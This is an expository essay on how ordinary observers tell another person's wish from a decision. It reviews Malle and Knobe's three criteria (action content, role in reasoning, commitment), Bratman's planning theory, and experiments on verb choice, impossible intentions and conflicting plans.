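# How observers tell a wish from a decision in another agent

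## Wishes, decisions and the observer's problem

People often have to judge whether someone merely wants to do something or has decided to do it. Psychologists treat this judgement as part of folk psychology, the everyday concepts, such as belief, desire and intention, that people use to predict and explain what others do. Philosophers had long studied the difference between wanting and intending, and developmental psychologists had begun to ask when children learn it. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) asked how ordinary adults draw it.

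In their opening example, Brian seems interested in asking Lisa to marry him. He talks it over with friends and writes about it in his diary, and his face glows whenever marriage comes up. Lisa is not sure whether he only wishes to propose or has decided to.

A desire is a state of wanting, wishing or hoping for something, and a person can have one without having decided to act on it. Someone can want world peace without planning to do anything towards it, or want to scream at the boss after firmly deciding not to. An intention is the state of having decided to do something, now or later. English speakers mostly use "want", "wish" and "hope" for desires, and "intend", "plan" and "decide" for intentions.

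Desires and intentions are both pro attitudes, the philosophers' term for favourable attitudes towards a state of affairs or an action. They usually come at different stages of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. The agent starts with beliefs and a number of desires, weighs the desires against each other, considers which she can satisfy, and reaches a decision, after which she only has to act. An observer trying to infer the agent's state sees neither the weighing nor the decision.

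An agent who has decided to do something still wants to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers of intention agree that anyone who intends to do a thing also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved to do it. Even someone who acts reluctantly, out of duty, wants to in this sense. So if Brian has decided to propose, he also wishes to, and his glowing face could mean either that he has decided or that he only wishes to. To tell which, Lisa needs evidence of something more than wishing.

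### What an intention adds

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives an influential account of what a decision adds to a wish. Bratman (1987) asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time of action. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment to act arrives, so it helps to settle some things early. The other is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, which is impossible if they have settled nothing in advance.

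An intention needs certain features to serve this purpose, and even a desire stronger than all competing desires can lack them. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* illustrates most of these features with his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening.

An intention controls conduct. If someone plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. If he only wanted a cab, he would still have to weigh that desire against whatever else he wanted at six.

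A decision also resists reconsideration. In Bratman's example, a person has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money with him. Bratman argues that such a person often should not compare the two evenings again at the correct prices, and that this can hold even where a new comparison would have favoured the concert. Reopening the question takes time and can unsettle other plans he has built around the first one. But if he comes to believe that he cannot do what he intended, he has to think again.

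A decision also calls for reasoning about means. Once Bratman has settled on the Sunday flight, he has until Sunday evening to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, which he wouldn't need to do if he only wished he were home.

Finally, an intention has to be consistent with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. Bratman could get to the airport by taking an afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before comparing the cab and the bus on speed and cost. Roughly, someone should be able to carry out all their plans together in a world where their beliefs are true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) says that he could want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational, but he would be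 making a mistake if he intended both.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for a reasoning system for any agent, human or robot, that cannot compute everything at once. One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans. A filter then removes options that conflict with those plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today needs to think only about ways to get it, such as the library or the bookshop. If she also plans to spend all her cash at lunch, the filter rules out paying cash for the book, but not buying it with a credit card.

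The design includes an override that, under certain conditions, lets the agent consider an option that clashes with its plan and weigh the two against each other. Bratman and his co-authors point out that the override's sensitivity matters a good deal, because an agent that reopens its plans at every surprise saves no thinking by having them, while one that hardly ever reopens them will miss changes that should have stopped it.

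Not everyone accepts that this makes intention a separate mental state. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief, whereas Cheng (2025) describes findings that people commit themselves in a way that an agent driven only by desire would not. Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe go further than Sinhababu and deny that intending is a mental state at all. On the simplest version of their view, a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already in the process of visiting it, even if there is little to observe yet.

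### Three separate questions

Those disputes are about what an intention really is, and Lisa doesn't need to settle them. She already has some concept of deciding, and she will apply it to Brian whether or not philosophers would accept it. What ordinary people take an intention to be is a question for psychology, and their concept might be cruder than Bratman's, or just different. Most research on observers is about this ordinary concept.

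Malle and Knobe explicitly set aside the philosophers' question and turn the philosophers' ideas into hypotheses about ordinary people. Bratman, for example, holds that intentions *ought* to be consistent. Malle and Knobe's corresponding hypothesis, which they did not test, is that observers will see no error in a person who wants to attend a colloquium at three o'clock and also wants to go running at three, but will see one in a person who knowingly intends to do both. This hypothesis about observers could be false even if Bratman is entirely right about rationality.

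Intending to do something is different from doing it *intentionally*. An intention is a state of mind, which may never lead to any action, while "intentionally" describes how a person acted. Bratman gives the example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. Suppose that they are a family heirloom and that he notices the wear as he runs. Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally. Yet he does not intend to, because he never works out how to do it and does not guide his running by the state of the shoes. In Bratman's view, people call actions intentional partly to assign responsibility, and this purpose should not shape an account of what is in the runner's mind.

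*Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) collects experiments which suggest that people without philosophical training distinguish a wish from a decision. In one, 132 undergraduates read about David, who flips a coin to settle whether he and his friends will go to a movie. The story varied whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he knew that tails meant going, and whether he had the unusual skill of making a coin land as he likes. The students then judged whether he *tried* to get tails, which served as the measure of intention, and whether he got tails *intentionally*. When David had both the desire and the knowledge, 81 percent said that he tried, compared with 21 percent when he had only the desire and 31 percent when he had only the knowledge. When he had both, 76 percent said that he got tails intentionally if he also had the skill, but only 3 percent said so if he lacked it.

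Another experiment separates blame for an intention from blame for an act. Joan Edmonds dislikes a new colleague, Jonathan Baite, who hates getting phone calls at home, and she gleefully decides to ring him at six the next morning. In one version she does so. In the other she dials her mother's number and a switchboard error connects her to Baite. The 72 students who read the story blamed her far more for the deliberate call than for the accidental one (5.7 against 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 7). But they blamed her for intending to call almost as much in the accidental version (4.9) as in the deliberate one (5.3).

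People can also call an act intentional while denying that the agent had the intention to do it. Knobe and Burra (2006) recount in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that most people say a company chairman who knowingly accepts harm to the environment harmed it intentionally, but most deny that harming it was his intention.

Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of an earlier study by Malle and Knobe. Participants rated how intentional various behaviours were, and their agreement was again high. This is encouraging for research on how people use the word "intentionally", but it leaves open whether they agree on who has decided and who is still wishing.

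### Why an observer should care

The first use Malle and Knobe give for telling a wish from a decision is prediction. If Lisa wants to know what Brian will do next, knowing his general preferences and habits helps somewhat, knowing that he wants to propose helps more, and knowing that he has decided to would help most.

An observer can seldom know another person's intentions, though, since nobody can find them out on every occasion. Desires predict any single act less well than intentions do, but they carry over from one situation to the next. In Malle and Knobe's example, Ben knows that Anne wants to make a lot of money. He can predict little from this about what she will do at this evening's party, but it helps him deal with her on many other occasions.

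Desires also explain a past action better than intentions do. A listener learns little from being told that a woman did something because she intended to do it. If told what she wanted to get out of it, the listener can see the broader aim behind the act and use it to make sense of other things she does.

The distinction also affects how an observer can influence the agent. An observer who knows the underlying desire can suggest another way to satisfy it, or try to block every way of satisfying it. An observer who wants to change a decision can argue against it, because decisions normally rest on reasons. If a woman announces that she intends to date her secretary, a friend can list the disadvantages, and may think her irrational if she has no reply. If she only admits to an urge, she can agree with every point and still feel it. Malle and Knobe suspect that people who want to change a desire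 therefore use other techniques, such as describing the secretary unflatteringly.

Speakers may also use the difference between a wish and a decision when they talk about third parties. They say "She has made a firm decision" when they want the listener to count on the act, and "she would really like to" when they want to allow that it may not happen.

These claims are plausible but not based on data. Malle and Knobe describe their account of what the distinction is for as speculation, and they offer the points about argument and third parties as hypotheses for later work. They did not measure how much better a known intention predicts behaviour than a known desire does.

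### Three criteria and one method

What they did test is a proposal about how observers tell the two states apart. It has three criteria:

- **Content.** An intention is always directed at an action of the agent who holds it, whereas a desire can be directed at anything.
- **Role in reasoning.** Observers tend to treat an attitude as a desire if the agent reasons from it, and as an intention if the agent's reasoning led to it.
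- **Commitment.** An agent who has decided is settled on a course of action and no longer treats the question as open.

On this proposal, an observer counts an attitude as an intention only if it meets all three criteria. Brian's attitude meets the first, since proposing would be his own act. The talks with friends and the diary suggest that he is reasoning about it, but they are consistent with his being either undecided or decided. Nothing in the story, such as a ring or a booked table, indicates that he has decided. By these criteria, Lisa should for now regard his attitude as a wish.

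Malle and Knobe's main method was to give students a sentence with the verb missing and ask them to choose the most appropriate verb from a list. One sample of 109 college students chose from "want", "hope", "intend", "plan" and "decide". A second sample of 206 undergraduates chose from the same verbs plus "need", which counted as a desire verb. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the share of students who picked a desire verb and the share who picked an intention verb.

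The design is useful because it keeps an action the same while changing the words around it. For example, students choose a verb to go between "Beth" and "to buy high-risk stock". In one version, buying the stock is her answer to a desperate need for money, and in the other she is afraid of losing a lot. Because the action is the same in both, any difference in the kinds of verb students choose must come from the surrounding information. The choices shifted broadly as predicted for all three criteria. Malle and Knobe also counted how newspapers and magazines use the same verbs, but this too is evidence about words.

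The researchers mention some minor weaknesses. The blanks were part of a mass-testing questionnaire, which was 40 minutes long for the smaller sample, and surely not everyone paid attention throughout. About 5 percent of that sample were non-native speakers whom the researchers could not identify. A handful of odd answers therefore means little.

The larger limit is that the method measures which word people choose for a written sentence. A student may reject a verb because it sounds wrong in the sentence, without thinking about anybody's mind. The sentence also includes the one fact that matters, right next to the blank, while Lisa has to find such facts herself among diaries and facial expressions, and may miss them.

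Writing about the law, Malle and Nelson make a related distinction between having a well-defined concept of a mental state and inferring that state accurately from behaviour. They say they have little to offer on the inference. Their own data show how large the gap between the two can be. People agreed closely when they rated how intentional 20 behaviours were on a scale, but when they had to answer yes or no, they split on 7 of the 20, with between 27 and 63 percent saying yes. Students' verb choices have a further limitation, because Beth is fictional and has no actual state of mind to check their answers against.

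## Whether the attitude is directed at the agent's own action

Brian can want to propose to Lisa, want her to say yes, want her parents to like him, and want the rain to hold off on the day. He can decide only on the first, because the others aren't things he does. Under Malle and Knobe's content criterion, people can intend only their own actions and what those actions directly control, such as being polite or being at a party tonight. An attitude that meets the criterion has "action content". An observer who sees that an attitude lacks action content can conclude straight away that it is a desire.

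The idea goes back to Aristotle, who remarked that people may wish for a certain athlete to win but do not choose it, since "we choose only what we believe might be attained through our own agency". In the 1970s Annette Baier stated it as a rule that a person's intentions must concern that person's own future actions. In *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, Ferrero (2013) lists eleven other philosophers who have defended the rule, then argues against it.

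Malle and Knobe also speculate about why ordinary people would think this way. In folk psychology, a desire for world peace doesn't by itself make anyone act. It has to combine with beliefs about what promotes peace, and then with a choice of what to do. An intention is the last state before the action, so it has to specify which action. Earlier states can be about anything, as long as they eventually lead to a state that specifies an action.

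### Newspapers and a midnight deadline

To see whether people's language follows the rule, Malle and Knobe took 30 to 100 uses of each of six verbs from American newspapers and magazines and coded whether the content of the attitude referred to the agent. It did so in 98 percent of cases for "intend", "plan" and "decide", and in 63 percent for "want", "wish" and "hope". They left out sentences in which "decide" means "judge", such as one about someone deciding that the British premier Macmillan should step down. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes some of the uses most likely to concern another person.

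If the newspaper figures also held for people's actual attitudes, 37 percent of desires but only 2 percent of intentions would be about something other than the agent. An observer who recognized such an attitude could be almost sure it was a desire. Attitudes about the agent, however, would be only about one and a half times as common among intentions as among desires, so Lisa learns very little from the fact that proposing would be Brian's own act.

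Two coders also rated how controllable the content was, on a scale from −2 to +2. They did not know which verb the writer had used, because the researchers had replaced every verb with "represent". The average ratings for desire verbs ranged from −0.28 for "wish" to 0.24 for "want", and those for intention verbs from 0.94 for "plan" to 1.46 for "decide". The gap remained among verbs with action content (0.62 for desire, 1.24 for intention). So even when people write about what someone wants to do, they tend to describe things less within that person's control than when they write about what someone intends to do.

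The experimental evidence comes from the task in which students fill in a missing verb. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94 percent of the 109 students chose a desire verb, nearly always "want". For "I am serious: I _____ to be back by midnight!", 82 percent chose an intention verb. The students switched verbs when the action became the speaker's own, even though "I am serious" makes the speaker sound equally determined in both sentences. This matters because some philosophers think a strong enough desire comes close to an intention. In a third item, Enja's husband is to pick up their daughter from the airport, and 85 percent said that Enja "wanted" him to.

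### The president, the jackpot and the duet

People sometimes say things that seem to break the rule that an intention is directed at one's own action. "I intend to be the next president" is about the result of an election, and "I intend you to marry my cousin's son" is about someone else's wedding. Malle and Knobe reply that such sentences may not be quite proper English. They also suggest that the first speaker may be using the verb loosely to mean that they really want to be president and will try everything to get there. The second sentence may be shorthand for "I intend to bring it about that you marry my cousin's son", which is about the speaker's own action. They add that these sentences are very rare, and that a few odd uses should not overturn a theory of the concept.

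The newspaper count supports their claim about rarity. But the replies also make the rule hard to refute, since any sentence that seems to break it can be treated as loose talk or shorthand. "Bring it about that" is also a broad phrase. Brian's friends might well say that he intends to marry Lisa, although he can't marry her unless she agrees. A strict reading of the rule allows him to intend to propose but only to want to marry her. A loose reading allows him to intend to bring the marriage about, but then it is unclear what the rule excludes, apart from things he cannot influence.

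Ferrero thinks the rule is wrong about intentions themselves. Suppose he intends to be at a party tonight and doesn't care how he gets there. He would be happy if somebody carried him there asleep. He is set on being there, not on any particular action of his own. He exercises his agency by keeping track of how things are going and stepping in when he needs to. Sometimes he may only have to watch, like a driver coasting downhill who is ready to steer but never has to. In Ferrero's view, the rule's defenders have noticed that the effort must start with the agent and have wrongly concluded that the intention must be about that effort. But he allows that a goal too remote from anything the agent can do may be only the object of a wish.

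Ferrero's argument is about what intentions are, so ordinary observers could follow Baier's rule even if Ferrero is right. But the argument suggests a less strict test for Lisa. She could ask whether Brian treats the marriage as something for him to see to, rather than whether marrying is strictly his own act.

The lottery is an easier case for the rule. "She bought a ticket with the intention of winning the jackpot" is good English, even though she has no control over the draw. Malle and Knobe reply that the sentence doesn't justify inferring that she *intended to win*. She intended to buy a ticket, and "with the intention of" gives her aim in buying it, which they count as more like a desire. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, uses the word less strictly. It describes a person who "intends" to win the lottery, while explaining that people don't normally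 judge such a person to have won *intentionally*.

Joint plans are harder to reconcile with the rule that agents can intend only their own actions. If two people plan to sing a duet, neither can do it alone, so by the rule neither can intend it. Malle and Knobe mention two possible solutions. Perhaps each singer only wants the duet to happen and intends to sing their own part. Or perhaps the pair is the agent, in which case "we intend to sing a duet" follows the rule because the same agent intends and acts. They do not choose between these solutions, and they have no data on how observers see the individual singers.

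### A concept or a rule of English?

The students' use of "hope" suggests that grammar partly determined their choices. Enja could hope that her husband will go to the airport, so by the content criterion "hope" should fit as well as "want". No one chose it, presumably because "Enja hoped her husband to pick up their daughter" is ungrammatical, as the sentence would also be with "decided".

A fairer comparison uses only "want" and "intend", since both verbs fit both midnight sentences. ("I intend you to be back by midnight" is stiff, but people can say it.) For someone else's action, 93 percent chose "want" and 3 percent "intend"; for the speaker's own, 15 percent chose "want" and 45 percent "intend". Grammar also can't explain why writers use "intend" for actions rated more controllable, since "She wants to win" and "She intends to win" are both grammatical. These two results are the best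 evidence that English speakers have a concept behind the verbs.

The picture is more complicated in other languages, many of which mark whether a clause is indicative, the usual form for stating facts, or subjunctive. Linglib's *Grano 2024*, a documentation page on the linguist Thomas Grano's study of seven languages, reports that the verb for "want" never takes an indicative clause, and neither does the verb for "intend" in the languages where Grano could test it. The verb for "hope" takes one in six of the seven. Greek is a useful case because it has no infinitive, so its pattern can't depend on the English "to". In an example from *Greek Mood-Choice Verb Entries*, "Ariadne intends to leave early" needs the subjunctive marker *na*, and the indicative marker *oti* is ungrammatical.

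"Intend" behaves grammatically like "want" and not like "hope", so the grammar doesn't follow the line between wishing and deciding. Grano's explanation still gives Malle and Knobe some support. He argues that a report of an intention describes the intention as *causing* what the person intends, and that an indicative clause cannot express this. Verbs such as "make", as in making someone leave, show the same restriction. (He explains the behaviour of "want" differently.) If he is right, bringing something about is part of what "intend" means in several languages. This is close to Baier's rule, except that what is brought about need not be the agent's own action.

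Grano points out in *Attitude Reports* that linguists do not expect every restriction of this sort to reflect meaning. And his evidence consists of judgements about which sentences are grammatical. A version of the midnight experiment in Greek or Romanian would be needed to show whether speakers of those languages use content to tell wishes from decisions.

There is also some doubt about whether "decide" and "intend" express a single concept, as Malle and Knobe assume when they add the answers together. In *Deciding Without Intending*, Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) gave 209 people a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme although he does not want the extra carbon emissions it will cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who rated deciding first gave an average of 5.87 to the statement that he decided to increase emissions and 3.63 to the statement that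 he intended to. In another version, 106 people ticked every description that applied to him, and 49 of them ticked "decided" but not "intended", while two did the reverse.

The result depends on the question asked, though. When Nolte and colleagues asked 104 people whether the chairman decided to cause environmental damage or only decided to start the programme, knowing that it would cause damage, most chose the second description. Most answered the matching question about intention the same way, and 91 of the 104 denied both that he decided to cause damage and that he intended to. So people may say "he decided to increase emissions" when they mean that he decided on something else and accepted the emissions. An observer who hears that someone "decided" to bring about a result should check whether the person was aiming at that result.

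### What the agent has to believe

Aristotle's remark contains a second condition, that people choose what they *believe* they might attain. The belief need not be true. In Malle and Knobe's example, a woman decides to start her car, unaware that the alternator is broken. An observer who knows about the fault will still say that she intends to start it. If she is confident that the car cannot start, Malle and Knobe expect the observer to say only that she wishes to start it.

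Philosophers disagree about how much belief an intention requires. Wayne Davis and David Velleman hold that someone who intends to do something must believe that they *will* do it. On a weaker view, they need only believe that they *can*. Alfred Mele requires less still, only that they don't believe they won't do it. Elizabeth Anscombe and Irving Thalberg reject even this requirement. Anscombe's example is a prisoner who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to.

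Malle and Knobe had no data on the question, but they expected observers to agree with Mele. The sentence "I intend to go to the party tonight but I'm sure that I won't" is baffling, and they think this is because the second half shows the speaker isn't committed.

Later experiments partly contradicted the view that an agent cannot intend what it believes to be impossible. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) gave 540 people one of five stories, several of them adapted from philosophers' examples. In one, a captured soldier called Arnold believes that brain chemistry makes it impossible to withstand the torture he faces. He thinks of his oath to his country and says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." In the other version, he believes it is possible. Participants rated whether the agent intended the action on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the five stories,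 the average was 6.32 when the agent thought the action possible and 5.25 when the agent thought it impossible. Believing the action impossible lowered the ratings, but most people evidently did not think it ruled out an intention.

The second experiment makes the finding less secure. Participants read about Sabrina, a physicist who says a certain proof is impossible but that she will solve it. Asked whether she "does intend" or "does not intend" to solve it, 94 percent said she does. But when the choice was between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 46 percent said she actually does, compared with 92 percent when Sabrina thought the proof was possible. Buckwalter and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have answered the first question from Sabrina's own view of herself. Or they may think such an intention is possible but irrational, and hesitate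 to attribute it to her on weak evidence. The researchers favour the second explanation, because people in a third experiment did attribute a real intention when the agent's behaviour gave stronger evidence of one.

Participants' answers to these stories count against the view that an agent must believe they can do something to intend it. The stories test the other views less well, because Arnold and Sabrina both announce "I will", so a participant could well think that they expect to succeed, despite what they say about impossibility. None of this shows how observers would judge someone who says "I intend to go, but I'm sure that I won't".

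The evidence so far concerns people describing other people, most of them fictional. In *The distinction between desires and intentions*, Perugini and Bagozzi (2004) asked how people see their own states. They were writing for attitude researchers, who often treated "desire" and "intention" as synonyms. In their first study, 188 participants rated their desires as less performable than their intentions, less connected to actions, and further off in time. In the second, 249 participants rated actions they both desired and intended as more feasible than actions they only desired. This difference appeared when the action was one or four weeks away, but not when it was four months away.

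If self-ratings are any guide, an action's feasibility gives an observer some help in telling a decision from a wish when the action is a week away, but little when it is months away. People can evidently regard a distant action as quite feasible without having decided on it. However, Perugini and Bagozzi's participants had direct access to whether they had decided, which an observer lacks.

### What it takes to satisfy each

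Suppose Lisa proposes to Brian before he proposes to her. If he wanted to be engaged to her, he now has what he wanted. But if he had decided to propose, he never carried out his decision. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, no matter how, while an intention succeeds only if the agent brings the thing about by acting on that intention.

Ferrero shows that an agent can do what he intended even if not everything goes according to plan. A man who intends to be at a party and plans to drive can take the train when his car breaks down, and he has still done what he intended. But if he wants to arrive by car to show off his new one, driving is part of his goal, and taking the train would not achieve it.

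A case that Roderick Chisholm described in 1966 shows that an attitude can cause an outcome without the agent carrying out a decision. A man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While driving, he is so upset by the thought that he can't steer properly, and he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Suppose he had also decided to poison his uncle the following week. That decision may have caused the death by making him nervous at the wheel, but he did not carry it out, because he wasn't guiding the car towards anyone. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they have found it very difficult to say in general which causal routes count as the right ones.

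Ordinary people also seem to care about how an agent's desire leads to the outcome. *Luck and Intentional Action*, a paper on how people judge lucky outcomes, proposes that people deny that someone achieved such an outcome intentionally because they see the agent's desire as only a weak cause when chance decides the result. In the situations where participants denied that the agent brought about the outcome intentionally, they also denied that it happened because the agent wanted it. This would explain how people judge the lottery winner, whose wish to win had almost nothing to do with which numbers came up. However, this evidence is about whether people think the agent acted intentionally, not whether they think the agent had an intention beforehand.

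The difference appears too late to help Lisa, who wants to know before anybody proposes whether Brian has decided. It is more useful to developmental psychologists, who can arrange for a child to get what she wanted by luck and then ask her whether she meant to do it.

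## Whether the attitude starts or ends the agent's reasoning

People often want to do things they haven't decided to do. A woman may want to devote her life to charity, or to slap an annoying co-worker, and never do either. By Malle and Knobe's second criterion, which addresses such cases, an attitude she reasons from is probably a desire, and one she reached by reasoning may be an intention.

In their example, a woman wants some chocolate. She didn't reason her way to this desire, but it starts her thinking about how to get chocolate. She believes the corner shop sells it, so she decides to go there, and that decision ends her reasoning.

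An agent who wants chocolate and believes that going to the shop will get it may come to *want* to go to the shop before she decides to go. According to Malle and Knobe, in folk psychology a wish to act has to pass two checks before it becomes a decision. She asks herself whether she can do it and whether she wants something else more. Both checks are quick for a trip to the shop, but they take longer if she wants to climb a mountain on Saturday, because she has to make sure that she is able to climb it and think about what else she would like to do that day. If the climb fails either check, she may go on wanting to do it without intending to.

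Observers don't seem to require the agent to pass the first check. Buckwalter and colleagues found that most people will say someone intends to do a thing he believes is impossible, at least if he announces that he will do it. The second check is probably more useful to Lisa. If Brian asks his friends whether marrying would mean giving up a job abroad, he is still comparing proposing with other things he wants. He has finished comparing if he tells them that he will turn the job down because he is going to propose.

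### Carl's donation and Beth's stock

Malle and Knobe tested the idea with the task in which students fill in a missing verb. The 206 undergraduates read that Carl "_____" to show his relatives how generous he is, so he "_____" to make a large charity donation. The donation is the conclusion of his reasoning here, and 97 percent chose an intention verb for it, with about half of them choosing "decide". In another sentence, Carl "_____" to make the donation but doesn't know much about charities. Only 43 percent chose an intention verb for that sentence, while 52 percent chose "want".

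The result was similar for the sentences about Beth's high-risk stock. When buying it was her response to needing money, 89 percent chose an intention verb for the purchase, compared with 30 percent when she was afraid of losing a lot.

These differences are large, but the sentences vary in more than the role of the attitude. Carl's ignorance and Beth's fear are also reasons to doubt that they are settled on acting, so the students may have responded to weak commitment and not to where the attitude came in the reasoning. The versions that present a conclusion also have two blanks joined by "so", and a student who has written "wanted" in the first has a stylistic reason not to repeat it in the second. A better comparison would mention Beth's fear in both versions: she needs money fast, so she "_____" to buy the stock, though she is afraid of losing a lot. If most students still chose an intention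 verb, her fear could not explain the original result.

Carl's ignorance also differs from Beth's fear. Her fear of losing money bears on *whether* to buy the stock, while his limited knowledge of charities bears mostly on *how* to give, a question he could face after firmly deciding to give something. In Bratman's account, a decision is what makes an agent start looking for means. This might be why more students chose an intention verb for Carl than for Beth, but that is a guess because there was only one story of each kind.

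The answers for the blanks at the start of the reasoning fit the hypothesis less well than those for the blanks at the end. For Beth's wish to make money fast, 91 percent of the students chose a desire verb, mostly "need". But 36 percent chose an intention verb for Carl's aim of impressing his relatives, even though he reasons from that aim to the donation. They evidently accepted that reasoning can start from an intention.

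Malle and Knobe also searched their sample of newspaper and magazine sentences for words such as "therefore", "because" and "in order to" that mark an attitude's role in someone's reasoning. Of 217 intention verbs, 42 came with such a marker, and 38 of those were conclusions. Of 183 desire verbs, 15 came with a marker, and 9 of those were starting points. One of the conclusions was a government's intention to introduce annual council elections in order to make financial decisions more responsive to voters.

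Malle and Knobe infer that writers have a strong tendency to treat intentions as conclusions and a weaker one to treat desires as starting points. An observer has to infer the attitude from its role in the reasoning, so she needs to know how often conclusions are intentions and starting points are desires. Writers used an intention verb for 38 of the 44 attitudes they marked as conclusions, and a desire verb for 9 of the 13 they marked as starting points. Thirteen sentences are too few to support much, and some may not test this criterion at all. In one published example, a cyclist wants *other people* to come riding with her, and an observer could tell from the content alone that this is a desire.

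Only 57 of the 400 sentences had any marker, so about six in seven gave readers no explicit sign of the attitude's role. Journalists usually have space to give reasons, so people watching each other in silence seem unlikely to get more help.

### Decisions that lead to more reasoning

Philosophers have pointed out that intentions can start reasoning and desires can result from it. Sinhababu, quoting Bratman, lists three central facts about intentions, one of which is that they serve as inputs to further practical reasoning. In the chocolate example, the woman's decision to go to the shop starts new reasoning about whether to walk or drive. Gilbert Harman and G. F. Schueler have argued that people can reason their way to a desire. The woman's desire to go to the shop is arguably an example, since she wants to go only because she has worked out that it sells chocolate.

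Malle and Knobe reply that they never claimed each attitude has one fixed place in reasoning. They hypothesize only that observers tend to infer a desire when an attitude starts the agent's reasoning and an intention when it concludes it. This reply is fair, because their hypothesis is about observers and not the attitudes themselves. But an observer who relied on this tendency would often misjudge agents who are carrying out a decision, because such agents do a lot of reasoning that starts from their intentions.

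A narrower version of the criterion avoids this problem. In their full model, Malle and Knobe say that observers classify an attitude as a desire if no reasoning led to it, and as a possible intention if some did. The observer looks only at what came before the attitude, so it no longer matters that a decision to go to the shop leads to thoughts about the car. Desires that result from reasoning are still a difficulty, though, and there is evidence that ordinary people believe such desires exist.

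Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, asked people how others can change their own minds. In one of their six experiments, 545 participants each read one of four stories about someone who wishes he had a desire he lacks. A ship's captain, for example, wants to turn away from a storm but admires braver captains and wishes he wanted to sail through it. Participants rated how easy it would be for the character to acquire the desire by thinking, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). The average was 4.51 if he had just learned something that made the action more worthwhile, such as that the captain would earn a large bonus, and 3.54 if he had not. If he forgot the good news or kept it out of his mind, the average fell to 2.40.

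So participants thought that a person with good reasons has a fair chance of reasoning himself into a new desire. An observer who holds this view can't conclude that Carl has decided to donate just because he reasoned his way to the idea, since his reasoning might only have led him to want to donate.

In another experiment, changing what characters wanted changed which intentions participants thought the characters could form, which supports the basic order in which intentions follow from desires. The 569 participants again read one of four stories, and this time rated the character's ability to form a particular intention. The captain, for example, cared more about either his safety or a quick delivery. Across the four stories, characters with sensible priorities received 6.29 out of 7 for their ability to form the sensible intention (returning to port, in the captain's case) and 4.63 for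 the foolish one. For characters with foolish priorities, the two ratings were almost equal, at 5.96 and 5.83.

This evidence has the advantage of not depending on which verb sounds best in a blank. But it concerns a different question, because the participants already knew what the character wanted and didn't have to work out whether he had decided on anything. They also disagreed with one another. Even when the character had sensible priorities, 30 percent gave the highest rating to his ability to form the foolish intention, while 14 percent gave the lowest. Cusimano and colleagues suspect that some people apply a rule of thumb that anyone can choose anything.

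### Conflicting wants and conflicting plans

The two checks would also explain why observers tolerate conflicts between desires but not between intentions. An agent starts with incompatible desires, and her reasoning is supposed to resolve the conflicts. So Malle and Knobe expect observers to find fault with a woman who intends to attend a talk and go running, both at three o'clock, but not with one who only wants to do both.

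An observer could use this expectation to work out which attitudes are decisions. Suppose Brian tells one friend that he is thinking of proposing at Lisa's birthday dinner, and another that he is thinking of going to a match in a distant city that evening. If he has noticed the clash, he has probably not decided on both. Lisa couldn't tell from this which of the two he had decided on, if either.

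Harner and Khemlani (2022), in *Reasoning about want*, tested part of this idea. They hold that people reason by imagining possibilities. A listener who hears that Jiro wants to be a pilot assumes that he isn't one and imagines a future in which he is. A listener who hears that he *plans* something imagines a future action that he can perform. Because listeners represent wants and plans differently, they should see no contradiction if Jessica plans to work at the weekend but wants not to, though they should see two plans that exclude each other as incompatible.

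In the fifth of their seven experiments, 48 people recruited online read 12 pairs of sentences, each about one person and two incompatible activities. In six pairs, the person *wanted* to do one thing and *planned* to do the other. Lucy, for example, wants to wake up at ten tomorrow and plans to wake up at eight. In the other six, the person planned both, like Keegan, who plans to spend the next hour alone and also with friends. The researchers randomly assigned the verbs to the activities, so the activities can't explain a difference between the two kinds of pair. Participants typed "yes" or "no" to say whether both sentences could be true at the same time, and could add a comment.

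The 48 participants answered "yes" for 65 percent of the pairs with a want and a plan, and 22 percent of the pairs with two plans. Thirty-two of them showed the predicted difference. *Desires can conflict with intentions; plans cannot*, an earlier conference paper that extends the same theory, also reports two experiments supporting the prediction.

Participants rejected 35 percent of the pairs with a want and a plan. If people clearly separate desires from intentions, hardly anybody should have difficulty with the sentences about Lucy. Some of the rejections are probably noise. In their next experiment, Harner and Khemlani asked 49 people the same question about unrelated sentences, such as that May has written three best-selling books and that she wants to be a doctor. Participants said that both could be true only 84 percent of the time. If the two groups were similar, careless or confused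 answers could account for almost half of the 35 percent.

The comments suggest another explanation for the rest. One pair concerned Henry, who wants a full refund on his movie ticket and plans to exchange it for another showing. A participant answered "no" because Henry couldn't get both a refund and an exchange. That is true, but it would matter only if he were going to try for both. Harner and Khemlani suggest that the participant may have read "wants" as an intention or may not have read the sentences closely. They also report a reviewer's idea that a refund and an exchange would both rid Henry of a ticket he didn't want, so it is strange for him to want the refund and not try to get it.

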